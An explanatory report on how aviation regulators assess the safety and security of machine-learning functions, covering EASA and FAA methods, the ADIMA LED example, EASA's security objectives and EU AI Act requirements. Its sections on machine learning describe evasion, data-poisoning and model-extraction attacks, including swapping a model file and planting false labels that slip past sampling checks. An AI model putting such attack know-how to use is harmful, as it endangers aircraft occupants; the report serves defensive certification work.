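# Breaches, vulnerabilities and mitigations in the safety assessment of AI-based aviation systems

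## How aircraft safety and security are assessed

An AI-based aviation system is an aircraft or ground system in which a machine-learning model does part of the work, such as finding the runway in a camera image or predicting when an engine part will wear out. A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Before an aircraft function goes into service, its maker must show an aviation authority that failures are acceptably unlikely or harmless. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The maker must also consider failures caused by attackers. Machine learning gives attackers new ways to cause failures, including tampering with the examples, crafting inputs that the model gets wrong, and studying the model's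 outputs.

Much of this technology is still at the research stage. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace and found that 39% concerned flight management and operation and 34% concerned predicting maintenance needs. They rated only three applications as hazardous, the second-highest grade on aviation's severity scale. They also argue that any new rules for AI have to fit the existing certification framework. That framework has two procedures. The safety assessment covers equipment failures and engineers' mistakes, and the security risk assessment covers deliberate interference.

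### The safety assessment

The system safety rule for large aeroplanes is numbered 25.1309 in both Europe and the United States. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to meet the rule, and a manufacturer may propose another.

A safety assessment starts from the system's functions rather than its parts. Engineers list the functions, then identify failure conditions by asking what would happen to the aircraft if each function were lost or did the wrong thing. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures. It includes the circumstances, since a fault that is trivial in cruise may be deadly just before landing. Engineers grade the severity of each failure condition as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

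Luettig and colleagues went through this exercise for ADIMA, an experimental system that recognises devices plugged into an aircraft computer. ADIMA measures how the voltage across a device changes with the current, and a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, uses the curve to identify whether the device is on an approved list and, if so, which one it is. The test devices were coloured LEDs for cabin and emergency lighting. If ADIMA recognises nothing, the cabin lights stay dark, which has no safety effect because the emergency lights suffice, but a complete loss of the emergency lights is hazardous. Reporting a healthy LED as broken leads to early maintenance, which is a minor condition. Reporting a dead LED as healthy is major, and mistaking another device for an LED and driving current into it could start a fire, which is catastrophic. The model's overall accuracy would therefore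 be a poor measure of safety, because it combines all these errors regardless of their severity.

Severity then fixes two further things, a limit on probability and a level of rigour in development.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
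| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

The probabilities are averages over the whole life of all aircraft of a type. They are also orders of magnitude, so the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

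The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from past accident rates. According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European advisory text, large aircraft had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused about a tenth of those. The authorities therefore set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all systems together and divided it equally among the failure conditions that could bring an aircraft down. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the assumed number of such conditions as 100, which makes the target 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The FAA has kept the values worked out for Concorde and warns that they are not accident-rate goals.

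Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the probability of failure instead. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and multiply the probabilities within each combination. In one of the FAA's examples, two components both have to fail. The first fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The second fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and its failure can go undetected for ten hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the first and 10⁻⁵ for the second. Their product is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

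Multiplying the probabilities of two failures is valid only if the failures are independent. A maker therefore has to look for common causes, such as a fire that reaches both components or a specification error in both. The FAA treats failures with a common cause as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA also will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

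Design mistakes need different treatment. Software does not wear out, but a faulty line of code will go wrong whenever the triggering input arrives, on every aircraft that carries it. Exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, so makers rely on development assurance, which is a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level, from A (strictest) to E, depends on the worst failure condition the system or item can contribute to. Makers usually work to industry standards: ARP4754 for whole systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. ARP4754 allows a lower level for an individual item when another, independent item guards against the same failure condition. For level A software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome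 on its own. It requires no such tests for level D. The ADIMA approach would need level A in emergency lighting and level D in cabin lighting.

In the last step, verification, the manufacturer checks the finished design against the probability limits and the other safety requirements, by analysis and, where necessary, by tests on the ground, in a simulator or in flight. Engineers check each system and then the whole aircraft, because two systems that are each acceptable may fail badly in combination.

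### The security risk assessment

The safety assessment covers external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of these events excludes sabotage. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, says in its summary of *ED-203A Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption."

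Regulators call a deliberate electronic attack on an aircraft or its supporting systems an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020) reproduces the definition from ED-202A, EUROCAE's companion standard on process. The definition covers accessing, using, disrupting, modifying or destroying information or aircraft system interfaces without authorisation. It includes malware but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, which fall under other rules. The Italian military added deliberate electromagnetic interference to its own procedure.

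*Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024) explains that a European rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, obliges manufacturers and their suppliers to identify, assess and mitigate security risks. For a method, EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* refers them to an acceptable means of compliance (AMC), *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020).

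The method begins with scope. The maker decides which systems to assess and writes down what it assumes about their surroundings, for instance who can reach the aircraft and how airlines look after their maintenance laptops. It then identifies the assets, the data, software and functions whose corruption could matter, and the paths by which an attacker could get to them. A described path from an attacker, through one or more vulnerabilities, to a failure condition is a threat scenario. (The standards speak of a "threat condition" when an attack is the cause, but the effect on the aircraft is of the same kind.)

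A hypothetical attack on the ADIMA lighting system shows how the security assessment builds on the safety assessment. Suppose that a mechanic loads the model into the aircraft from a laptop, and that the aircraft computer accepts any file in the right format. The model file is an asset, and the lack of further checks is a vulnerability. An attacker infects the laptop and replaces the file with a model that mistakes other devices for LEDs. This could cause a fire, which the safety assessment has already classified as catastrophic. The security engineers therefore don't need to reassess the severity, but they must determine the level of threat, which is how feasible the attack is given the existing protection.

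Risk combines severity and level of threat, and the maker has to decide whether it is acceptable. EASA sets no universal threshold. An attack with a major safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. If the risk is too high, the maker adds a security measure, which is a technical or organisational protection credited in the assessment with stopping or limiting the threat scenario. In the example, it might be a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that the aircraft computer checks before accepting a file. The maker then reassesses the risk and repeats the cycle until every residual risk, meaning the risk left after accounting for the security measures, is acceptable. Even with the signature, an attacker could still steal the signing key or corrupt the model before it is signed. EASA allows vulnerabilities to remain as long as nobody can exploit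 them to produce an unacceptable effect.

The maker must also show that its security measures work. EASA expects a combination of analysis, robustness tests, inspections and reviews, and adds tests from an adversary's viewpoint only "when necessary". A measure can therefore receive credit without anyone having seriously tried to defeat it. Security measures can be assigned a security assurance level, the counterpart of the development assurance level. After the aircraft enters service, the maker must keep the protection effective and assess threats it did not foresee.

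The standards have been only partly updated. EUROCAE replaced the 2014 standard ED-202A with *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), which mainly changes the description of the security process and the analysis of modifications. EASA's AMC 20-42 still cites ED-202A, as Papageorgiou (2026) confirmed on EASA's website in July 2026 in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. ED-203A has no successor so far. The American standards body RTCA, which issues the same texts as DO-326 and DO-356, runs a joint committee with EUROCAE, and RTCA's *WG 72 Plenary meeting joint SC 216 Meeting Minutes 4 September 2025* (2026) gives March 2029 as the planned publication date for a full revision. A manufacturer seeking European approval today therefore uses a process from 2014 and methods from 2018, both older than most of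 the research on attacking machine learning in flight.

American law is less settled. The FAA proposed a general security rule in August 2024 and meanwhile imposes special conditions on individual aircraft types. RTCA (2026) minutes of a December 2025 meeting record a plan for the rule to take effect late in the first quarter of 2026. By 1 June, the FAA had still not sent the final text to the White House budget office for approval, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

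### Why a failure gets a probability and an attack a grade

Engineers estimate failure rates from the records of many similar parts. If thousands of similar pumps have run for years, engineers know roughly how often the next ones will fail, because the same physical processes wear them all out and nobody chooses when a pump fails. The FAA restricts its probability figures to contributors that are "statistically controllable" in this sense.

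An attacker can wait for the worst phase of flight and try another method after a failed attempt. Once a method works against one aircraft, it may work against every aircraft with the same software, so a probability that was close to zero can become high within a day without any change to the aircraft. There is also no record from which to estimate a rate. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, knew of no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics (aircraft electronics) when it published *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) in July. Multiplying probabilities in the fault tree is also no longer valid, because someone who has broken into the computer that controls two components may be able to cause both to fail, even if those failures would coincide by chance only once in ten billion flight hours.

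Security engineers therefore grade how hard an attack would be ("the difficulty of attacking" in AMC 20-42), based on the skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it requires. They can rank these grades, but they cannot multiply "low" by "moderate" and compare the result with a probability such as 10⁻⁹. The grades also go out of date as technology advances. At the December 2025 meeting, committee members debated a draft method for airlines that bases the likelihood of a threat on attackers' present capability and ignores technical progress. The justification was that airlines redo the assessment every six months. The same shortcut would be much harder for an aircraft manufacturer to defend, because an aircraft design stays in service for decades.

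Security assessments grade the likelihood of an attack rather than calculating it, and safety assessments under the FAA's circular also treat unintentional human error without a failure rate. The FAA considers it unfeasible at present to calculate the probability of errors by crews or mechanics, so it asks manufacturers to verify that people will notice a problem and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it. For design mistakes, the assessment sets a level of rigour for the development work. There is dispute, however, about how well experts can judge the likelihood of an attack.

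The safety and security assessments inform each other. The safety assessment supplies the failure conditions and their severities, which security engineers need to judge how serious an attack would be. If the security assessment shows that one attack path leads to two channels that the fault tree treats as independent, the architecture may have to change. Security measures can also fail. For example, a signature check that rejects a genuine file could leave the aircraft without its emergency lighting, and engineers need the safety assessment to determine how severe that would be. A participant in the December 2025 meeting made the same point about logging security events, which has risks for both safety and security. The exchange continues once the aircraft is in service, when EASA expects the manufacturer to consider whether a reported malfunction was an attack.

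### What changes when the target is a machine-learning model

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match a large set of examples. Inference then applies those numbers to new inputs. For ADIMA, the examples were laboratory measurements of LEDs, and inference happens when the aircraft computer starts up and scans its connections. EASA uses the term AI/ML constituent for the part of a system that contains the model and the processing around it.

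A model is dependable, at best, on inputs like those its developers used to train and test it. They therefore define an operational design domain, the range of conditions and inputs for which the AI/ML constituent is designed and tested. For a camera that guides a landing, this might specify the light, the weather and the types of runway. ADIMA also contains a second network that reconstructs each measured curve, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the device is unlike anything in the training data. This network is a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them.

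Assessors cannot find a model's behaviour in any line of code, and the program may run perfectly and still return a wrong answer. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning lists the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges. Luettig and colleagues conclude that current standards do not apply directly, partly because the data specify what the model does and partly because inspecting its inner workings reveals little. Attackers can exploit this in three main ways.

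In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's input during operation so that its output is wrong. For example, an attacker might alter the electrical behaviour of an unapproved device so that ADIMA identifies it as an LED. Redundancy is a weak defence because two copies of the same model will make the same error on the same input, which is a common-cause failure. It is also debatable whether some evasion attacks fit the definition of the threat. Someone could lay a pattern beside a runway to mislead a landing camera without touching any computer, and this could be classed as either an electronic interaction or a physical attack, which the definition excludes.

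A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants, for example by putting false labels on some of the laboratory curves. The digital signature in the earlier example would not prevent this, because the maker would sign the model without knowing it was corrupted. The security assessment therefore has to cover the people who collected and labelled the data, perhaps years before the aircraft flies.

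In an oracle attack, an attacker queries a model and studies its answers to copy it or prepare another attack. This need not affect any aircraft. In the terms of AMC 20-42, it does not change the severity of a threat scenario but raises the level of threat, because an attacker with a copy of the model can rehearse an evasion attack without time pressure.

### Vulnerability, attack, breach and safety effect

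News reports about aviation and hacking tend to confuse vulnerabilities, attacks, breaches and safety effects. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has done so. An attack is an attempt to use a vulnerability. A breach occurs when an attacker gets past at least one of a system's protections. A safety effect is a resulting failure condition that affects the aircraft or the people in it.

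A serious security breach can leave flight safety unaffected. If criminals steal a million passenger records from an airline's booking system through an unpatched server, every aircraft still flies as safely as before. A false signal sent to a single aircraft is a much smaller breach, but if the receiver's checks pass it as genuine, it puts false information into a system on which the crew or the autopilot relies. Whether this affects safety depends on what happens next, for instance on whether a second instrument disagrees or the pilots notice. The Government Accountability Office describes a real weakness of this kind in another report, also called *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from September. The applications that pilots use to exchange text messages with the ground have limited authentication, so an attacker could send a fraudulent cancellation of a clearance. This might cause only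 a delay, or it might cause a safety problem.

Aviation authorities can treat a vulnerability as a safety matter before any attack occurs. In January 2025, Transport Canada issued an order to correct an unsafe condition on certain Bombardier aeroplanes. The FAA adopted its own directive in February 2026 (*The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes*, National Law Review, 2026). The remedy was to fit locks to network interfaces to prevent unauthorised connections.

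## What regulators ask of a function that uses machine learning

The rules for large aeroplanes, including the system safety rule 25.1309 and the security rule CS 25.1319, also apply to functions that use machine learning. EASA considers these rules still valid, provided that new standards and methods of showing compliance fill the gaps. Its fullest attempt at such methods is Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. Issue 2 consists of numbered objectives, many with "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept as meeting the objective.

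The Concept Paper is not law, and EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance. However, EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. One candidate was an AI-based system for detecting other air traffic, which might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

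Issue 2 covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system gives people information or suggestions, such as a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm. At Level 2, it also makes and carries out decisions, but a person can intervene in every one. Issue 2 leaves Level 3, where people have little or no part in the operation, for a later issue.

### From a model's errors to a failure probability

For ordinary software, engineers rely on development assurance instead of a failure probability. A machine-learning model does not fit this scheme because it will be wrong on some inputs even if its developers made no mistake. Objective SA-01 therefore requires every AI-based system to have a safety assessment that addresses the peculiarities of machine learning. EASA's standard is that the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

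EASA suggests nine steps for deriving a failure probability and a set of safety requirements from a model's errors. The table applies them, with invented figures, to ADIMA, the experimental system that identifies LEDs from their electrical behaviour. In the failure considered, ADIMA reports a dead emergency LED as healthy, which is a major failure condition.

| Step | What the maker does | ADIMA, with invented figures |
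|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the model's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it | A curve of voltage and current goes in, and a device type and condition come out |
| 2 | List the ways in which the AI/ML constituent can fail | A dead LED passes as healthy |
| 3 | Choose a metric and set a first threshold | Share of dead LEDs that pass as healthy: at most 1% |
| 4 | Translate the metric into a probability of failure | 0.2% on the training data |
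| 5 | Estimate how much worse the model may do on new data, and set a margin | Up to 0.3 percentage points worse |
| 6 | Recalculate the probability with the margin | 0.5% |
| 7 | Work out the effect of the processing that follows the model | A monitor rejects nine in ten of these errors, which leaves 0.05% |
| 8 | Find out where errors are unusually frequent, and deal with them | Errors cluster in the cold, so the scan waits until the cabin is warm |
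| 9 | Derive safety requirements | The monitor must reject at least 90% of these errors |

If an emergency LED fails once in 1,000 flight hours, unnoticed failures occur about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour (10⁻³ × 0.0005), well below the limit of about 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition.

The fifth step is the hardest. The error on the data used for training, or in-sample error, is usually lower than the error on new data, or out-of-sample error. The difference is the generalisation gap. Nobody can measure the out-of-sample error directly, since it concerns data that the developers have not seen, but statistical theory or tests on separate data can put a ceiling on the gap:

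out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + ceiling on the generalisation gap

If the ceiling is too high to be useful, the maker can constrain the learning process or change the system around the model.

Such a ceiling has two weaknesses. It holds for "almost all data sets", so there is a small chance that the training data were unrepresentative and the ceiling is wrong. It also applies to the average over all inputs, so a model could stay below it and still fail badly in one part of its operational design domain. That is the reason for the eighth step. EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

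A maker that relies on testing alone can also need a prohibitive amount of data. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the maker needs about 300,000 tests without an error. For 1 in 10 million it needs about 30 million, and for 1 in a billion about 3 billion. Adding a monitor or an independent second system can allow the model itself a higher error rate, but the maker then has to show that the two do not fail together. EASA asks for particular care over this, such as checking that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

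Under SA-01, the maker is also expected to detect inputs from outside the operational design domain and to keep the system safe when they occur. EASA notes that this can be fairly simple when the input is a handful of sensor values but is much harder with images. An attacker makes it harder still, because a monitor that checks only the light, the weather and the type of runway will accept an image in which all three are within limits but somebody has laid a misleading pattern on the grass.

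Under Issue 2, EASA will at first accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at development assurance level A or B, the two highest. EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that no means of compliance exists yet for some of the difficult objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows. An independent backup usually lets makers assign an item a lower level, but EASA does not allow this inside an AI/ML constituent. These rules would exclude ADIMA from emergency lighting. The error in the table is only major, but ADIMA's worst error there, driving current into the wrong device and starting a fire, is catastrophic and so requires level A.

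These calculations don't cover attacks, because they apply only when inputs arrive as they do in normal operation, and an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who has found a single curve that ADIMA misreads can present it every time, which makes the error rate 100% rather than 0.5%. The results of the eighth step would help an attacker because they show where the model is weak. Keeping the error rate low is still worthwhile, but the maker needs a separate argument about attackers.

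### The three security objectives

EASA bases that argument on AMC 20-42, the security risk assessment for aircraft, and adds three objectives for machine learning.

IS-01 requires the maker to identify the information security risks that affect safety, for each AI-based system "and its data sets". Including data sets widens the assessment considerably. The assets of a conventional system are mostly on the aircraft or in the maker's software environment, while those of a model include the laboratory, the labelling contractor and any public collection of images that the developers used.

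As a means of compliance, EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. For a longer list of threats, it refers makers to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EASA warns against treating oracle attacks as merely a loss of intellectual property. It describes evasion rather narrowly, as "small perturbations" of the input that greatly change the output, which is how researchers often set up the problem with digital images. An attacker outside an aircraft can make larger changes, as long as nobody notices or removes them in time. A maker that tested only for small perturbations would follow EASA's wording but might miss these easier attacks.

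IS-02 requires the maker to document how it will mitigate the risks it has found. EASA expects protections specific to machine learning in addition to the ordinary ones, and again points to ENISA's list. It notes that some of these protections appear to match its objectives for learning assurance, its term for the planned steps that give confidence in a model and the data behind it. A record of where every training example came from, for instance, helps to trace both accidental labelling mistakes and tampering. But mistakes and tampering call for different checks. A reviewer who checks one label in a hundred will probably notice that a contractor has been careless throughout, but will probably miss thirty false labels among a hundred thousand. If thirty are enough to plant the behaviour an attacker wants, the maker cannot simply count its quality check as a security measure.

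Under IS-03, the maker must validate the protections and verify that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The maker can do this at any verification step during development. EASA gives examples for two of the three kinds of attack: STRIP, a test for poisoned models, and adversarial test cases for evasion. It gives no example for oracle attacks, perhaps because successful protection is harder to define when a model must give answers to be useful and every answer reveals something about it.

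The security assurance level, which runs from 1 to 3, determines how strictly the three objectives apply. In the most demanding cases, the maker must satisfy an objective "with independence", which in aviation practice means that someone other than the developer checks the work. In less demanding cases, the maker must satisfy the objective but doesn't need independent checking. In the least demanding cases, the maker and the authority negotiate what is needed. This scale is separate from the one for development assurance.

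Requirements are less developed outside aircraft certification. EASA says the principles of AMC 20-42 "could be used" in fields such as maintenance and air traffic management until it writes methods specific to them. Makers and operators must also manage the security of their own organisations under the regulations known as Part-IS.

EASA writes that the security of machine learning is still under study and that no generally recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It adds that the initial protection of a machine-learning application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. IS-03 is therefore harder to meet than it looks. A maker that protects a file with a digital signature can rely on decades of public attempts to break signature schemes, but one that trains its model to resist altered images has to produce most of the evidence itself, for its own model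 and threat scenarios. A new attack method may then invalidate this evidence while the aircraft is still in production.

EASA concludes that systems containing machine learning should be resilient and should fail "safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks. One way to achieve this in ADIMA would be a conventional circuit that limits the current to every device. Even if an attacker passed off another device as an LED, that device would not receive enough current to start a fire. The maker could then defend the design without showing that the model resists every attack.

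Issue 2 has a procedure called safety risk mitigation for makers that cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or for explaining the model's behaviour. These makers add a further layer of protection. EASA does not let them use this procedure to make up for an incomplete safety or security assessment, so they must still assess who could attack the model.

### The draft specifications and Proposed Issue 3

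Since 2024, EASA has been extending the Concept Paper and, through rulemaking project RMT.0742, turning it into rules. The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2 and list the regulations that EASA intends to amend, from airworthiness and air operations to drones, aerodromes and Part-IS.

The first result was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It contains draft "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI, meant to apply across aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and systems that combine different kinds of AI and have a high impact on safety. It grades hazards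 in five classes, from fatalities to no impact, and uses these classes to assign assurance levels from AL 2 to AL 6.

If that summary is accurate, functions whose failure would be hazardous could become eligible under the draft. Issue 2 excludes both level A and level B, whereas the draft apparently excludes only functions whose failure would be catastrophic, which correspond to level A. The numbering supports this reading, since AL 2 corresponds to level B in Issue 2. The evidence about attacks has not improved to match, so safety would have to depend more on the security objectives than it does under Issue 2.

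The draft is not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that on 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting responses to them. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general specifications to individual fields. Until then, a manufacturer with a real project works under the existing certification rules and any special conditions it agrees with EASA.

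EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). The security assessment stays compulsory. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the maker carries out the safety, security and ethics assessments in full however minor the application, and only the depth of the later work varies.

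The wider scope brings new things to protect. Reinforcement learning commonly takes place in a simulator, and an attacker who tampers with the simulator can make the model learn unsafe behaviour without touching any stored data. At Level 3 the person overseeing the system may be remote or absent, so the maker can no longer assume that a pilot will notice a strange output and take over. The blog also reports tentative acceptance of ready-made models, including large language models, under strict limits on how critical the function may be. The maker of an aircraft system seldom knows what such a model was trained on, which makes it hard to assess "its data sets" as IS-01 requires.

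The most debatable new proposal is to give credit for a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and has given no credit for the accidents the system prevents. Under Proposed Issue 3, as mefby describes it, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, the level could not fall below a set minimum, and a board at EASA would decide each case.

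A reasonable argument for this is that if a traffic detector prevents collisions, delaying it for years over a small risk of false alarms may lead to avoidable deaths. But the evidence of that benefit would come from experience in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody attacked the system. An attacker could make a normally helpful detector give false warnings on many aircraft at once. A maker claiming the credit would need to show that the benefit holds under its own threat scenarios, or keep the security requirements at the original level.

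### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI across the economy and sets the strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article lists poisoning of training data, poisoning of ready-made components that the developer obtained from someone else ("model poisoning"), inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. This list overlaps heavily with EASA's, but it covers model poisoning more explicitly than anything in IS-01 does.

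Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves aviation products to their own regulator. Instead, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, which gives EASA its powers. Under this amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. The amendment covers airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements. Aircraft makers will therefore face Article 15's requirements through an aviation specification, which EASA will apply during certification.

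The EU has since changed the timetable. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. An aircraft maker's obligations will begin when the aviation rules take effect rather than on either date, so the delay mainly gives EASA more time to finish those rules.

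A European standard on the cybersecurity of AI is also in preparation. iTeh's *prEN 18282* summarises the draft, which is supposed to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Aviation has a separate route through Article 108, so aircraft makers would not automatically have to use the standard. It could still be useful to them, because EASA's IS-03 requires protections to be effective but gives no way to tell whether they are.

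### The United States and the joint industry standard

The FAA has no equivalent of IS-01 to IS-03. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for the agency's own work and a statement of principles. The FAA wants to work within the existing certification system, begin with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where it can. It also distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change. This distinction matters for security as well as safety, because a maker can test a fixed model against attacks and then install exactly that model, whereas attackers could poison a model that keeps learning after it is approved.

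The FAA's proposed security rule of August 2024 covers aircraft systems in general and does not treat machine learning separately. It would require makers of large aeroplanes, engines and propellers to identify and assess the risks from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions, mitigate them as far as safety requires, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protection. The rule was still not final at the beginning of June 2026, so the FAA still imposed such requirements through special conditions. An American applicant with a machine-learning function thus has a general duty to deal with electronic attacks but much less guidance than a European one on poisoned data or misleading images.

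An industry standard for developing machine-learning systems in aviation is meant to bring the European and American approaches together. It is numbered ARP6983 at the American standards body SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A joint committee has been drafting it for several years, concentrating on models that learn from labelled examples and are then frozen. In Issue 2, EASA planned to complete its own means of compliance partly from this standard and partly from the results of the security committee run by EUROCAE and RTCA. The full revision of the security standards is not due until March 2029. A maker may therefore have an agreed process for building a model well before it has an agreed method for judging how hard the model is to attack.

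### What counts as acceptable

None of these texts sets a permitted number of breaches or vulnerabilities. EASA's criterion, as in the general security assessment, is that the residual risk to safety must be acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the product's certification specification. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and the FAA's proposal would require mitigation as necessary for safety. The numerical limits in the safety assessment, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, apply to failures, not attacks.

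Judging a system by its number of vulnerabilities would penalise thorough searching, because a maker that searched hard and found forty would look worse than one that searched for a week and found two. The number also does not reflect severity. A single weakness that lets an outsider replace the model on every aircraft of a type may be unacceptable, while dozens that at worst cause a cabin light to fail may be tolerable. Limits on a model's errors under attack raise a similar problem. Almost any image model can be fooled by some input, so a rule that allowed no errors would exclude the technology, and a rule that allowed a fixed percentage would not account for what the errors do to the aircraft.

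Because of this flexibility, two competent assessors can disagree about the same evidence. EASA tries to limit the disagreement by asking for proportionate evidence. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions that an authority might ask an applicant, such as how it protected its data sets, how it will detect cyber threats after deployment, and which parts of the evidence need independent assessment. The answers have to come from the applicant's own threat scenarios and from evidence that its security measures work.

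## Records of attacks and breaches in service

An applicant can offer the record of past attacks as one kind of evidence. Several bodies count cyber events in aviation, with totals in the thousands each year, but most of these events concern websites, email and office computers. Interference with satellite navigation is the only attack on an aircraft function that anyone has measured on a large scale.

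### Reported cyber events

The broadest count comes from EATM-CERT, the computer emergency response team for European air traffic management. It belongs to EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic control across Europe. Airlines, airports, air traffic control providers, suppliers and authorities on five continents send it details of cyber events. The team adds events it detects itself and removes the victims' names. *Cyber in aviation* (Mana, 2025) gives its totals as 2,700 events for 2022, 6,320 for 2023 and 8,630 for 2024. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026), citing EATM-CERT, gives about 9,200 for 2025.

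These totals are a poor measure of how often attacks occur. According to EATM-CERT's *2024 Report on Cyber in Aviation* (2024), the 2.3-fold rise from 2022 to 2023 came from larger contributions by a wider range of organisations. The totals also cannot be converted into rates, because they have no common denominator, such as a number of companies or flights.

An event also need not be a breach. ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, defines a cyber event as any observable occurrence in a network or system and reserves "cyber incident" for events that harm aviation safety, security, efficiency or capacity. Fraudulent websites were the largest category in EATM-CERT's data for 2023, at 32% of events, and nearly all of them targeted airlines and other aircraft operators. A criminal can put up a fake booking page without getting past any of the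 airline's protections. Phishing made up 23% of events, malware 12%, floods of traffic meant to knock a website offline 9%, hacking 6% and ransomware 2%. The method was unknown in 15% of cases.

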